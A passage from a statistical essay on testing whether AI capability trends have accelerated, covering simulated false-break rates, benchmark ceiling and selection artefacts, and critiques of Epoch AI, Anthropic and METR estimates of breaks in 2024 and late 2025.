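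When the evidence is strong, the assumed break rate can still have little effect on whether we conclude that a break has occurred. With 23 points and a standard deviation of 5, the probability of a break is 88 percent for someone who expects one every 30 years and above 99 percent for someone who expects one every two years. But they will still disagree about whether the new growth rate will last, because the first gives a 10 percent probability to another break within the next three years and the second gives 78 percent.

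## Testing whether the method finds false breaks

If an analyst reports a 90 percent probability of a break, about nine in ten such reports should be right. The analyst needs simulated records to check this, because the real record contains only one history of AI progress. In a simulation, the analyst decides whether each record contains a break, and so knows which reports are right.

### Simulated series with and without a break

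The analyst first fits a straight line to the real scores, then simulates new scores by adding random errors to the line at the real release dates, which preserves the long gap after GPT-4. The simulated series has realistic spacing and noise but no break. The analyst runs the whole procedure on it, including the search over dates and the estimation of the noise, and records the posterior probability of a break. After a thousand repetitions, the rate of false breaks is the share of series in which that probability passes the analyst's threshold. To measure how often the method finds real breaks, the analyst repeats the test with a kink of known size added to each series.

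Each simulated point should be as noisy as the real point it represents. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that ECI estimates from before 2023 are highly uncertain, so simulated scores for those years should vary more. Ideally, the simulation generates benchmark scores for every release, refits the index and then selects the frontier points. A simulation that starts with finished frontier points can't reveal errors in the earlier steps.

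A formula is enough to work out the simplest case. The earlier example had a known break date, a standard error of 3 points a year, an effect-size prior with a standard deviation of 5, and even prior odds. If growth was 10 points a year before the break, the last column shows a doubling of the growth rate.

| Posterior needed to announce a break | False breaks | Rises of 5 found | Rises of 7 found | Rises of 10 found |
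|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 63% | 84% | 98% |
| 80% | 2% | 24% | 49% | 83% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 13% | 32% | 71% |

With a threshold of 80 percent, false breaks are rare, but the method misses half of all rises of 7 points a year. Finding no break is therefore weak evidence that growth was steady. Epoch AI raised this problem when it found no acceleration on WeirdML, where it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Planting breaks in a series that short would show how large an acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

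If the no-break model is exactly right, the Bayes factor for a break averages 1 over many series. It can therefore reach 4 in at most a quarter of them and 20 in at most 5 percent, even if the analyst recalculates it after every release. These limits help to check the software, because a higher rate of false breaks means that either the code has a mistake or the simulated data differ from what the model assumes. It is also useful to violate the model's assumptions on purpose, with drifting errors or a changing set of benchmarks, to see how badly the method fails.

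### The Rosetta Stone acceleration tests

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* contains the main published test of this kind for AI capabilities. Its simulation creates AI models (600, for example) at random dates over about ten years. Their capabilities rise along a straight line that becomes steeper at a set date, such as the start of 2027. The noise in the example has a standard deviation of 0.05 capability units, or about 1.2 ECI points. Thirty benchmarks get harder at a constant rate. The simulation scores each model on a random quarter of them and discards scores below 5 or above 95 percent.

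The researchers then estimated capabilities from these scores alone and fitted a line with one break, mainly to the frontier models, estimating the break's date as part of the fit. They counted an acceleration as detected if the later slope divided by the earlier one exceeded a threshold. They tried accelerations of two, four and eight times, noise from half to four times the baseline, and versions in which a quarter or all of the AI models sped up.

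When the researchers simulated steady growth, the method falsely reported an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average, with a range of 14 to 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. When all the models sped up and noise was at its baseline level, the method detected a doubling within two to three months. Detection took 4.1 times as long on average at the highest noise level as at the lowest, but the size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

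A false-alarm rate of 38 percent means an alarm is weak evidence. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would have a Bayes factor of only 1/0.38, or 2.6. Someone who gave acceleration a 10 percent probability beforehand would then raise it to about 23 percent. The paper recommends using the method only to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. Epoch AI's public summary says the method reliably detects a doubling within two to three months but doesn't mention the false alarms.

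The detection rule probably causes much of the trouble, because it doesn't account for uncertainty in the slopes. In the earlier example with a release every two months, the new slope has a standard error of 12 points per year after one release. If true growth is a steady 10 points per year, noise alone will make the estimated rate at least double about 20 percent of the time, and searching for the best break date adds more false alarms. The rule can also miss real accelerations. On real scores, the same method put a break in April 2024 and estimated that growth rose by a factor of 1.95, which didn't count as a detection because the paper's threshold was 2. If the simulations used that threshold too, the estimate for a true doubling would fall below it about half the time, however much data accumulated.

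The paper's appendix lists accelerations of 2.5 and 5 times, which don't match those in the main text, and it lacks the detailed false-alarm results that the main text promises. The simulated errors are also independent and normally distributed. Of four statistical tests, one found the real errors compatible with a normal distribution and three did not. All four check only the shape of the distribution, so they can't detect errors that drift over time.

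### Breaks created by the trend model

When a model that allows only kinks mistakes a jump for a change of slope, its errors follow a recognizable pattern. In the earlier example with a 5-point jump after 2.4 years, scores just before the jump fall up to 2.2 points below the fitted line, those just after it are up to 2.8 points above, and the last ones drop below it again. Adding a jump term prevents the mistake but makes the new slope slower to measure. With noise of 2 points and a release every two months, the analyst needs about seven releases after the break to measure the slope as precisely as four would with a joined line, which means waiting another six months.

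Drifting errors are harder to handle. Several successive releases may share a base model or suit the current benchmarks unusually well, so scores can stay above the trend for a year and then fall below it. Suppose there are 18 evenly spaced points with a possible break in the middle, and neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further step. The variance of the estimated change in slope is then 2.1 times what it would be with independent errors. At the 80 percent threshold, an analyst who ignores the correlation will report false breaks in 10 percent of series, compared with 2 percent in the table.

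The main sign of correlated errors is a run of neighbouring scores on the same side of the fitted line. The analyst should look for these runs around the one-break fit, because a straight line fitted to a series with a real break produces them too. A model with correlated errors corrects the standard error, but the 18 points then contain about as much information on the change of slope as nine independent ones. They give only a rough estimate of the correlation, so its prior will matter.

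### Breaks created by the data

Keeping only the record-setting models can make an increase in releases look like faster progress. Suppose measurement errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of five equally capable models will score 2.3 points above their true level on average, and the best of twenty will score 3.7 points above it. If developers go from five serious attempts a quarter to twenty within a year, the measured frontier rises 1.4 points even if capability hasn't changed. A bend in the frontier is therefore suspect if the average serious release stays on its old trend.

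In its April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI tried three alternatives to the usual list of records. The first used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. This avoids selecting on the score, but someone has to decide which releases count. The second used the best score available on each day, and the third drew straight lines between records to get a daily value, so that frequent releases would not look like faster progress. Daily values weight every month equally but add no information. Eighteen records since GPT-4 become nearly 1,300 daily values, and an analyst who treated these as independent would find breaks almost everywhere.

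Ceilings on old benchmarks make the newest scores unreliable. *A benchmark is a sensor* used a simple model to estimate how precisely one result on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, determines an AI model's ECI. A score of 50 percent determined the ECI to within 0.75 points, but a score of 95 percent only to within 4. By that estimate, one result in the middle of the range provides as much information as about 28 near the top. If the leading models are close to the ceiling on most benchmarks, the frontier may seem to slow down and then leap when evaluators add harder tests.

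The analyst can check for this by leaving out scores above 90 percent and seeing whether the bend moves or disappears. Epoch AI now requires at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent before it gives a model an ECI, though it also keeps that model's more extreme scores. Leaving those out would remove some of the data on the most capable models, which an analyst needs to detect a recent break.

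New benchmarks cause a different problem, because researchers design them with current models in mind. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and the time horizon could therefore be a shared measurement artefact. If so, the agreement between the two series would not independently confirm the acceleration. A bend that appears when new benchmarks enter the index and weakens in a refit without them would be a sign of this artefact. But that refit makes the ceiling problem worse, because recent models score near the maximum on the older benchmarks. Only benchmarks with mid-range scores on both sides of the suspected break avoid both problems, and there are few of them.

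*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports two tests that provide some reassurance. The researchers refitted the scale a hundred times with random sets of benchmarks removed, and 95 percent of the estimated growth rates were between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. They also compared benchmarks on which laboratories had publicly reported results with benchmarks on which they hadn't. Models seemed 0.12 units more capable on the first group, a difference that could easily have been chance. Even if the difference was real and arose entirely after April 2024, it would explain at most about a quarter of the extra progress the paper found after that date. Neither test rules out an artefact that all the benchmarks share.

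A few models with time horizons longer than the longest tasks can create a bend in the trend on their own. Suppose the longest tasks take 30 hours and the success curve has the same slope as in the earlier example. A model with a 60-hour horizon would succeed on 65 percent of the longest tasks, and one with a 120-hour horizon on 77 percent. With ten such tasks, chance alone moves the success rate by about 15 percentage points, so the data can't reliably distinguish the two models.

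A bend that vanishes when the analyst removes the last one or two models is suspect for this reason. The analyst can record only that those models' time horizons exceed some length, but then these models provide little information about how fast growth has become. It is better to build and time longer tasks, though this is expensive and can also change the estimated trend. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that METR's estimated rate of progress became much higher when it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in its Time Horizon 1.1 update.

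Errors in the human times seem to matter less for the growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in the timings. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, although a systematic error in the human times could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test from the data whether METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks. If so, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, which would tend to hide an acceleration.

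### Posterior predictive checks

An analyst can compare the real data with data generated by the fitted model to look for problems that nobody has thought to simulate. In a posterior predictive check, the computer draws a set of parameters from the posterior, uses them to generate a new series on the real release dates, and repeats this many times. If the real series looks unlike almost all of the simulated ones, the model is missing something. The prior checks described earlier work the same way, but they draw parameters from the prior and don't use the scores.

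The comparison can be a plot or a number T chosen to expose a particular fault:

p = probability that T(simulated series) > T(real series)

A value close to 0 or 1 indicates a poor fit. To look for drifting errors, the analyst can count how often neighbouring points are on opposite sides of the trend. With 18 points and independent errors, this should happen about 8.5 times on average. If it happens only four times in the real series, the model has a problem, because independent errors would produce four or fewer crossings only about 2 percent of the time. To look for a hidden jump, the analyst could use the largest gain between successive records as T. To look for ceilings, T could be the scatter of the last few scores compared with the rest.

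Passing a check means little if the check would probably have missed the fault. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, connect this to the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, which has a high chance of exposing an error if one exists. Counting crossings in 18 points is not a severe test, because even if neighbouring errors had a correlation of 0.5, four or fewer crossings would occur only about three times in ten. Posterior predictive checks are also lenient because the model was fitted to the same data used to test it. Comparing each forecast with the next release avoids this, but uses only one new point at a time.

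### When every candidate is wrong

A high posterior probability of a break doesn't show that the one-break model describes the data well. The probabilities of all the candidate models add up to 1, so if one of them does much better than the others, its probability approaches 1 even if it is also wrong. As Gelman and Shalizi put it, Bayesian updating concentrates on the best available approximation to the data, and the result may or may not be accurate about the quantity of interest. For a long series, they give

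posterior probability of a model ≈ prior × exp(−n × (d − d*))

up to a constant. Here n is the number of data points, d measures how far the model's predictions are from the true distribution, and d* is the smallest such distance among the candidates. The formula doesn't depend on whether d* is zero, which would mean that one candidate is right.

For example, suppose growth rises evenly from 8 to 16 points a year over four years, and the noise is 2 points. The best-fitting kinked line bends exactly in the middle, where its growth goes from 10 to 14 points a year. Its d is smaller than the best straight line's by 1/6 for each data point. With 18 points, the kinked line therefore typically makes the data about 20 times as probable as the straight line does, before any penalty for its extra parameters. With 60 points the factor is about 22,000, even though there was no break.

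A predictive check probably wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the kinked line is never more than 0.7 points from the true curve. Even in a direct comparison of the two models, an analyst would need about 270 observations in those four years for the data to favour the smooth curve by a factor of 20. Both models show average growth rising from 10 points a year in the first half to 14 in the second. But their forecasts for two years after the series ends differ by almost 9 points, because growth on the smooth curve keeps rising.

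One objection to Gelman and Shalizi's argument is that an analyst who takes smooth acceleration seriously should add it to the list of candidates. Epoch AI did something similar when it compared eight curves, five of them smooth and accelerating. Gelman and Shalizi reply that no list will contain every possibility, and adding "none of the above" would not solve the problem because it could greatly change the other probabilities. They prefer to check a model against the data, see how it fails and expand it. In their own study of how redrawing electoral districts affects partisan bias, they began with two parallel lines, but a plot showed that the slopes differed. After expanding the model, they changed their conclusion and found that redrawing mainly reduced bias rather than favouring one party.

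Both approaches are useful. Adding the obvious alternative models takes little work, and a probability of a break is still informative as a comparison between named models. But the analyst should describe it as such a comparison and report the predictive checks beside it.

An expanded model for AI progress would contain both a steady curvature and a kink. The two are hard to separate with so few data points, because a kink in the middle of an evenly spaced series can reproduce 94 percent of the bend in a smooth curve. Estimating both makes the standard error of the kink four times as large. In the running example, it would rise from 3 points a year to 12, and recovering the original precision would require 16 times as many data points.

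Tracking the estimated date as new models arrive takes less work and can help distinguish a real kink from smooth acceleration. The date of a real kink should stabilize. If progress is accelerating smoothly, the best-fitting kink stays in the middle of the series, so its date moves forward by about six months with each additional year of data.

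## What published analyses of AI acceleration show

Most published claims that AI progress has sped up come from least-squares fits. Moss's and Korenblit's refits of METR's data are Bayesian, but neither gives a probability that a break occurred. Readers have to calculate that probability from the published estimates and an assumption about how often breaks occur.

### The break of April 2024

Epoch AI fitted its kinked line to the 17 models that set a record on the ECI between December 2021 and December 2025. The line's slope rose on 8 April 2024 from 8.3 to 15.5 points per year, a factor of 1.85. When Epoch AI refitted the line to resampled data, 90 percent of the estimates of this factor were between 1.3 and 3.1. The kink improved the fit only moderately, reducing the typical error from 3.7 points with a straight line to 2.8.

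The published Bayes factor of 5.7 came from BIC, which has its own default prior. The formula for an estimate and its standard error allows a more suitable prior. On a log scale, the interval from 1.3 to 3.1 puts the estimate 2.3 standard errors above no change, as in the earlier example of a rise of 7 points with a standard error of 3. With a prior standard deviation of 0.5 for the log ratio, the Bayes factor is 3.9. This calculation assumes that errors are normal on the log scale and that the resampling interval is a fair measure of the uncertainty, including uncertainty about the date.

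Over a four-year record, an analyst who expects one break every 25 years would then put the probability of a break at 40 percent, while one who expects a break every five years would put it at 83 percent.

The early slope is the weakest part of the analysis. Only six of the 17 models came out before the break, and four of those six appeared within 14 weeks in the winter of 2021–22. In those weeks the record rose from 104 to 119. It reached 126 with GPT-4 a year later, then rose by less than a point over the next year. The early slope of 8.3 points a year therefore averages very uneven growth. The early scores are also imprecise, with an interval from 82 to 110 for Gopher, the first of the six. Epoch AI found that leaving out the models from before 2023 did not substantially change its conclusions, but it did not compare the kink with smooth exponential growth.

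Epoch AI also found a 40 percent rise in the growth rate of METR's time horizon, dated to October 2024. From March 2023 to October 2024, the longest horizon rose from 5 minutes to 30, entirely within the flat range that Fithian found. This makes growth before the break look faster than it was, so the true change may have been larger.

### Eight curves on four metrics

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested for acceleration by forecasting. It fitted eight curves to the early part of a series, measured how well each predicted the results of models released in the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The candidates were a straight line, a line with at most one kink, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and five smoothly accelerating curves, the most extreme of which becomes infinite at a finite date.

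The separate lines gave the best forecasts for the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A single straight line did best on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools.

This is a better test than comparing how closely the curves fit past data, because a flexible curve does not score better for fitting noise. But it does not give a probability of a break. Epoch AI checked how stable the ranking was by dropping observations, and several accelerating curves came close to the best on each of the three metrics. Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

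The winning candidate also had an advantage because it used the distinction between reasoning models and others, which analysts knew to be important by 2026 but could not have known in early 2024. The ECI forecasts started with data up to June 2024, before the first reasoning model, so the earliest rounds had no data for the reasoning-model line. Successive rounds also covered many of the same releases, so they were not independent tests.

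The three metrics that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

### Anthropic's slope ratio

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic looked for a later bend in the capability trend. According to a summary titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic used its own version of the index, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It split the series at an earlier model, fitted a line to each part, and divided the later slope by the earlier one.

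| Model at the break | Release date | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Moving the break ten weeks later, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, more than doubles the later slope and hardly changes the earlier one. A later break leaves fewer models and less time for measuring the new slope. If the later of two scores is 2 points too high, the slope between them will be 3 points a year too steep when they are eight months apart, and 12 points a year too steep when they are two months apart.

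The ratio of 4.28 is not stronger evidence of acceleration than 1.86. If Mythos Preview was ready about two months after Opus 4.6, a slope of 67.4 points per year means a gain of about 11 points, compared with fewer than 3 on the old trend. A single jump of about 8 points on top of the old trend would explain this gain just as well as a slope four times as steep. Nobody could tell the two explanations apart until more models came out.

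An analyst who places the break just before an unusually strong model is choosing the date to suit the data. Averaging over possible break dates would correct for this, but it requires standard errors, which a slope ratio alone doesn't include. Mythos Preview's score was especially uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic accepted that the trend had bent upwards but attributed this to advances by its human researchers.

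### The frontier in autumn 2026

Epoch AI updated its trend with data from 1 September 2026. It fitted one line to the 13 reasoning models that had set a record and another to 10 record-setting models without reasoning, starting with GPT-4. The line for reasoning models rose 14 points a year, and the other rose 6. In September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, their line was already 4.7 points higher, or about nine months of growth at the slower rate.

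This jump probably explains why the earlier analysis dated the break to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. Fitting a kink to data with a jump places the break too early, and the two lines here would cross in February 2024 if extended. The April date is therefore weak evidence against reasoning models as the cause.

The size of the change depends mostly on which models represent the old trend.

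| Models used for the old trend | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records from December 2021 to the break | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 |
| Non-reasoning records, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6.4 | 14.2 | 2.2 |
| Overall records, March 2023 to June 2024 | 2.3 | 14.2 | 6.2 |

Half of the models in the second row were behind the best reasoning model when they came out, so that row reflects the difference between two kinds of model more than the difference between two periods. The third row uses only five models, and GPT-4 strongly influences its slope because the other four came out at least 11 months later.

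GPT-4 has the same influence on the evidence for a break. Without it, the 17 records from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Fable 5 lie close to a single line rising about 16 points a year, with a typical scatter of 1.4 points. Extending that line back to March 2023 gives a score of 112 for GPT-4, which actually scored 126. Either growth was slow for a year after GPT-4, or GPT-4 was far above the trend.

The BIC comparison gives a Bayes factor of more than 100,000 for a kink when run on all 18 records since GPT-4, compared with 5.7 for the series that began in 2021. In the longer series, the older models scored low enough for one straight line to pass fairly close to every point. Starting with GPT-4 removes those models and opens the series with an exceptionally strong release, so progress over the following year looks slow. The calculation behind the 100,000 figure also assumes that GPT-4's score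 is exact, although its 90 percent interval is nine points wide.

The September data provide little evidence of another break. Allowing the trend for the 13 reasoning models to change slope on 1 October 2025 raises their estimated growth from 12.5 to 16.9 points a year after that date, an increase of 4.4 with a standard error of 2.3. With a prior standard deviation of 5 for the change, the Bayes factor in favour of a break is about 2. Allowing for uncertainty about the noise and the date would lower it.

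According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind also reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a constant rate, even though AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. This is some evidence against a speed-up across all laboratories, but outsiders cannot easily check an internal index.

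### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The main claim of a later break comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR had access to internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies have given it free access to their models.

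EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports two estimates from METR. METR's statistical estimate was that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Its overall judgement was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3.

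Mowshowitz presents the range from 1.3 to 3 as a confidence interval but doesn't state its level, so an analyst can't convert it to a Bayes factor. A 90 percent interval would give a factor of about 9, while a 50 percent interval would give about 1, which is no evidence. The range also reflects METR's prior beliefs and private evidence, so combining it with another prior would count some information twice.

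The statistical estimate does have a level. The table uses the same formula and prior on the log ratio as for the 2024 break. It assumes the break date was known in advance and that a break could have occurred at any time in the 31 months from March 2024 to October 2026. METR's results also ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it varied the method. The second row treats that range as if it were a 95 percent interval, and the third combines both sources of uncertainty.

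| Uncertainty about the factor of 1.9 | Bayes factor | Probability of a break, if one occurs every 25 years | If one occurs every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published interval, 1.5 to 2.8 | 490 | 98% | > 99% |
| Range across methods, 1.1 to 2.9 | 7 | 42% | 82% |
| Both | 3 | 24% | 67% |

With the published interval, the break rate hardly affects the result. When the uncertainty includes the choice of method, the evidence is about as weak as it was for the 2024 break in Epoch AI's first analysis. The second and third rows are rough, because a range across methods is not a confidence interval and the methods may not be equally good. But the published interval alone clearly overstates what the scores can establish. Treating the date as known also favours a break, since October 2025 may have seemed the natural date only after the scores were available.

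Outsiders cannot check most of the remaining evidence. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted material was open to several interpretations.

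Identifying the cause depends even more on judgement. According to EconoTimes, METR estimated that AI might account for about 80 percent of the current acceleration but had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. In informal polls, some employees gave estimates as high as a factor of 12, but METR gave these little weight. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the gains of late 2025.

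The unreleased models in METR's data affect both the size and the shape of the change. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic earlier published a factor of about 1.7, which rose to 1.9 when the series included recent internal models. dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways to see how well other explanations fit the same scores.

| Trend | Change in slope |
|---|---|
| METR's trend, with a change of slope only | 1.9 times |
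| Jump at Mythos and a new slope | 1.63 times |
| The same jump, but a new slope only ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview | 1.69 times |

Multiplying an old rate of 15 points a year by 1.9 gives 28.5 points a year, and multiplying it by 1.63 gives 24.5, so the gap between the forecasts grows by 4 points each year. dprkay gives no measure of fit and no penalty for the extra parameter, so the charts show that a jump is plausible but not that it is more probable. dprkay agreed that METR's evidence rules out a jump with no change in slope.

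Another redrawn chart leaves out the Mythos models. The remaining models improve by 34.8 points a year, while the Mythos line above them rises by 27 to 29 points a year. If both trends continued, the lines would soon cross, so at least one slope must be temporary. dprkay suggests that the smaller models were catching up by being trained on Mythos's outputs. If so, part of Anthropic's recent growth rate will not last, even if the break was real.

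dprkay's own guess was that growth had been about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and had only recently reached twice that rate. This would be closer to smooth acceleration than to a single kink. dprkay also warned that the error bars were large enough for the whole pattern to be noise that happened to match what people expected.

### The scores of November 2026

Part of the apparent 8-point gain from GPT-6 Astra to Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, came from revisions to the index. Bogaart and colleagues reported Astra's score as 169, up from 166 in September, which reduces the gain to 5 points. The switch to the Bayesian method moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

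Epoch AI's September trend predicted 168 for that date, with a 90 percent prediction interval from 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored 174, the top of this interval, and a steady trend would produce a score at least that high about one time in 20. Bogaart and colleagues were right to call the score "just one data point", since it would favor even a rival model that had predicted exactly 174 by a Bayes factor of only about 4.

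METR's update of 20 November is good evidence that fast growth continued but weak evidence that it became faster, although it is sometimes read as confirming a new acceleration. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months for the original plot. These figures equal 3.3 and 3.0 doublings a year, a difference of 11 percent, and the update used a new task set that included much longer tasks. When ErnestScribbler changed only how the human times were treated, the doubling time moved by almost as much.

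It also included tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results describe only the models' current level, so they cannot show whether progress on such tasks has accelerated. However, they show that the trend in checkable tasks may reveal little about other work.

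Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark trends with the length of real tasks that AI completes inside companies. At 80 percent reliability, horizons predicted from the ECI were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio would not affect the growth rate, but Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. The comparison covers only four months and the two measures use different tasks, but it bears more directly on whether research is speeding up.

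### Separating the two breaks from their causes

The evidence for the 2024 break has strengthened since Epoch AI first reported it, because later models stayed on the steeper line. The record rose by 32 points between June 2024 and June 2026. Even after subtracting a possible 5-point jump, the rise is about 14 points a year, faster than any of the three estimates of the old rate. The remaining doubt is mainly about the years before 2024, which had few record-setting models with imprecise scores, and about whether new benchmarks stretched the scale. Better scores for old models could help with both questions, but more releases will not resolve either.

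Most of the evidence for a break in late 2025 comes from one laboratory, Anthropic. Its scores suggest a faster rate of improvement, but the size of the increase depends on the method, and a one-time jump could explain part of it. Data from the industry frontier add a Bayes factor of about 2 up to September, and Fable 5.2 adds at most about 4. This evidence could reasonably persuade someone who already expected AI to speed up AI research, but someone who expects a break every 25 years should still be uncertain unless they trust METR's reading of the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

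Even when a break is real, the proposed explanation for it may be wrong. Around the time of the 2024 break, developers introduced reasoning models, spent more computing power on each answer and made heavier use of reinforcement learning. These changes came within a few months of one another, so the date of the break is not enough to identify its cause. The steady trend on WeirdML is mild evidence that reinforcement learning caused the break, because developers did not train for that kind of task, but the WeirdML record is short and a break there might have gone undetected.

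Explanations of the later break differ, although they concern the same scores. Anthropic credited its human researchers when Mythos Preview appeared, METR later gave AI most of the credit, and nostalgebraist suggested that Anthropic was benefiting from reasoning training a year after OpenAI did. Suppose an analyst puts the probability that the later break was real at 67 percent, as in the last row of METR's table, and the probability that AI assistance was the main cause, if the break was real, at 70 percent. The probability that the break was real and mainly caused by AI assistance is then 47 percent. A steeper trend line would raise the 67 percent figure, but raising the 70 percent figure requires evidence about how the research was done.
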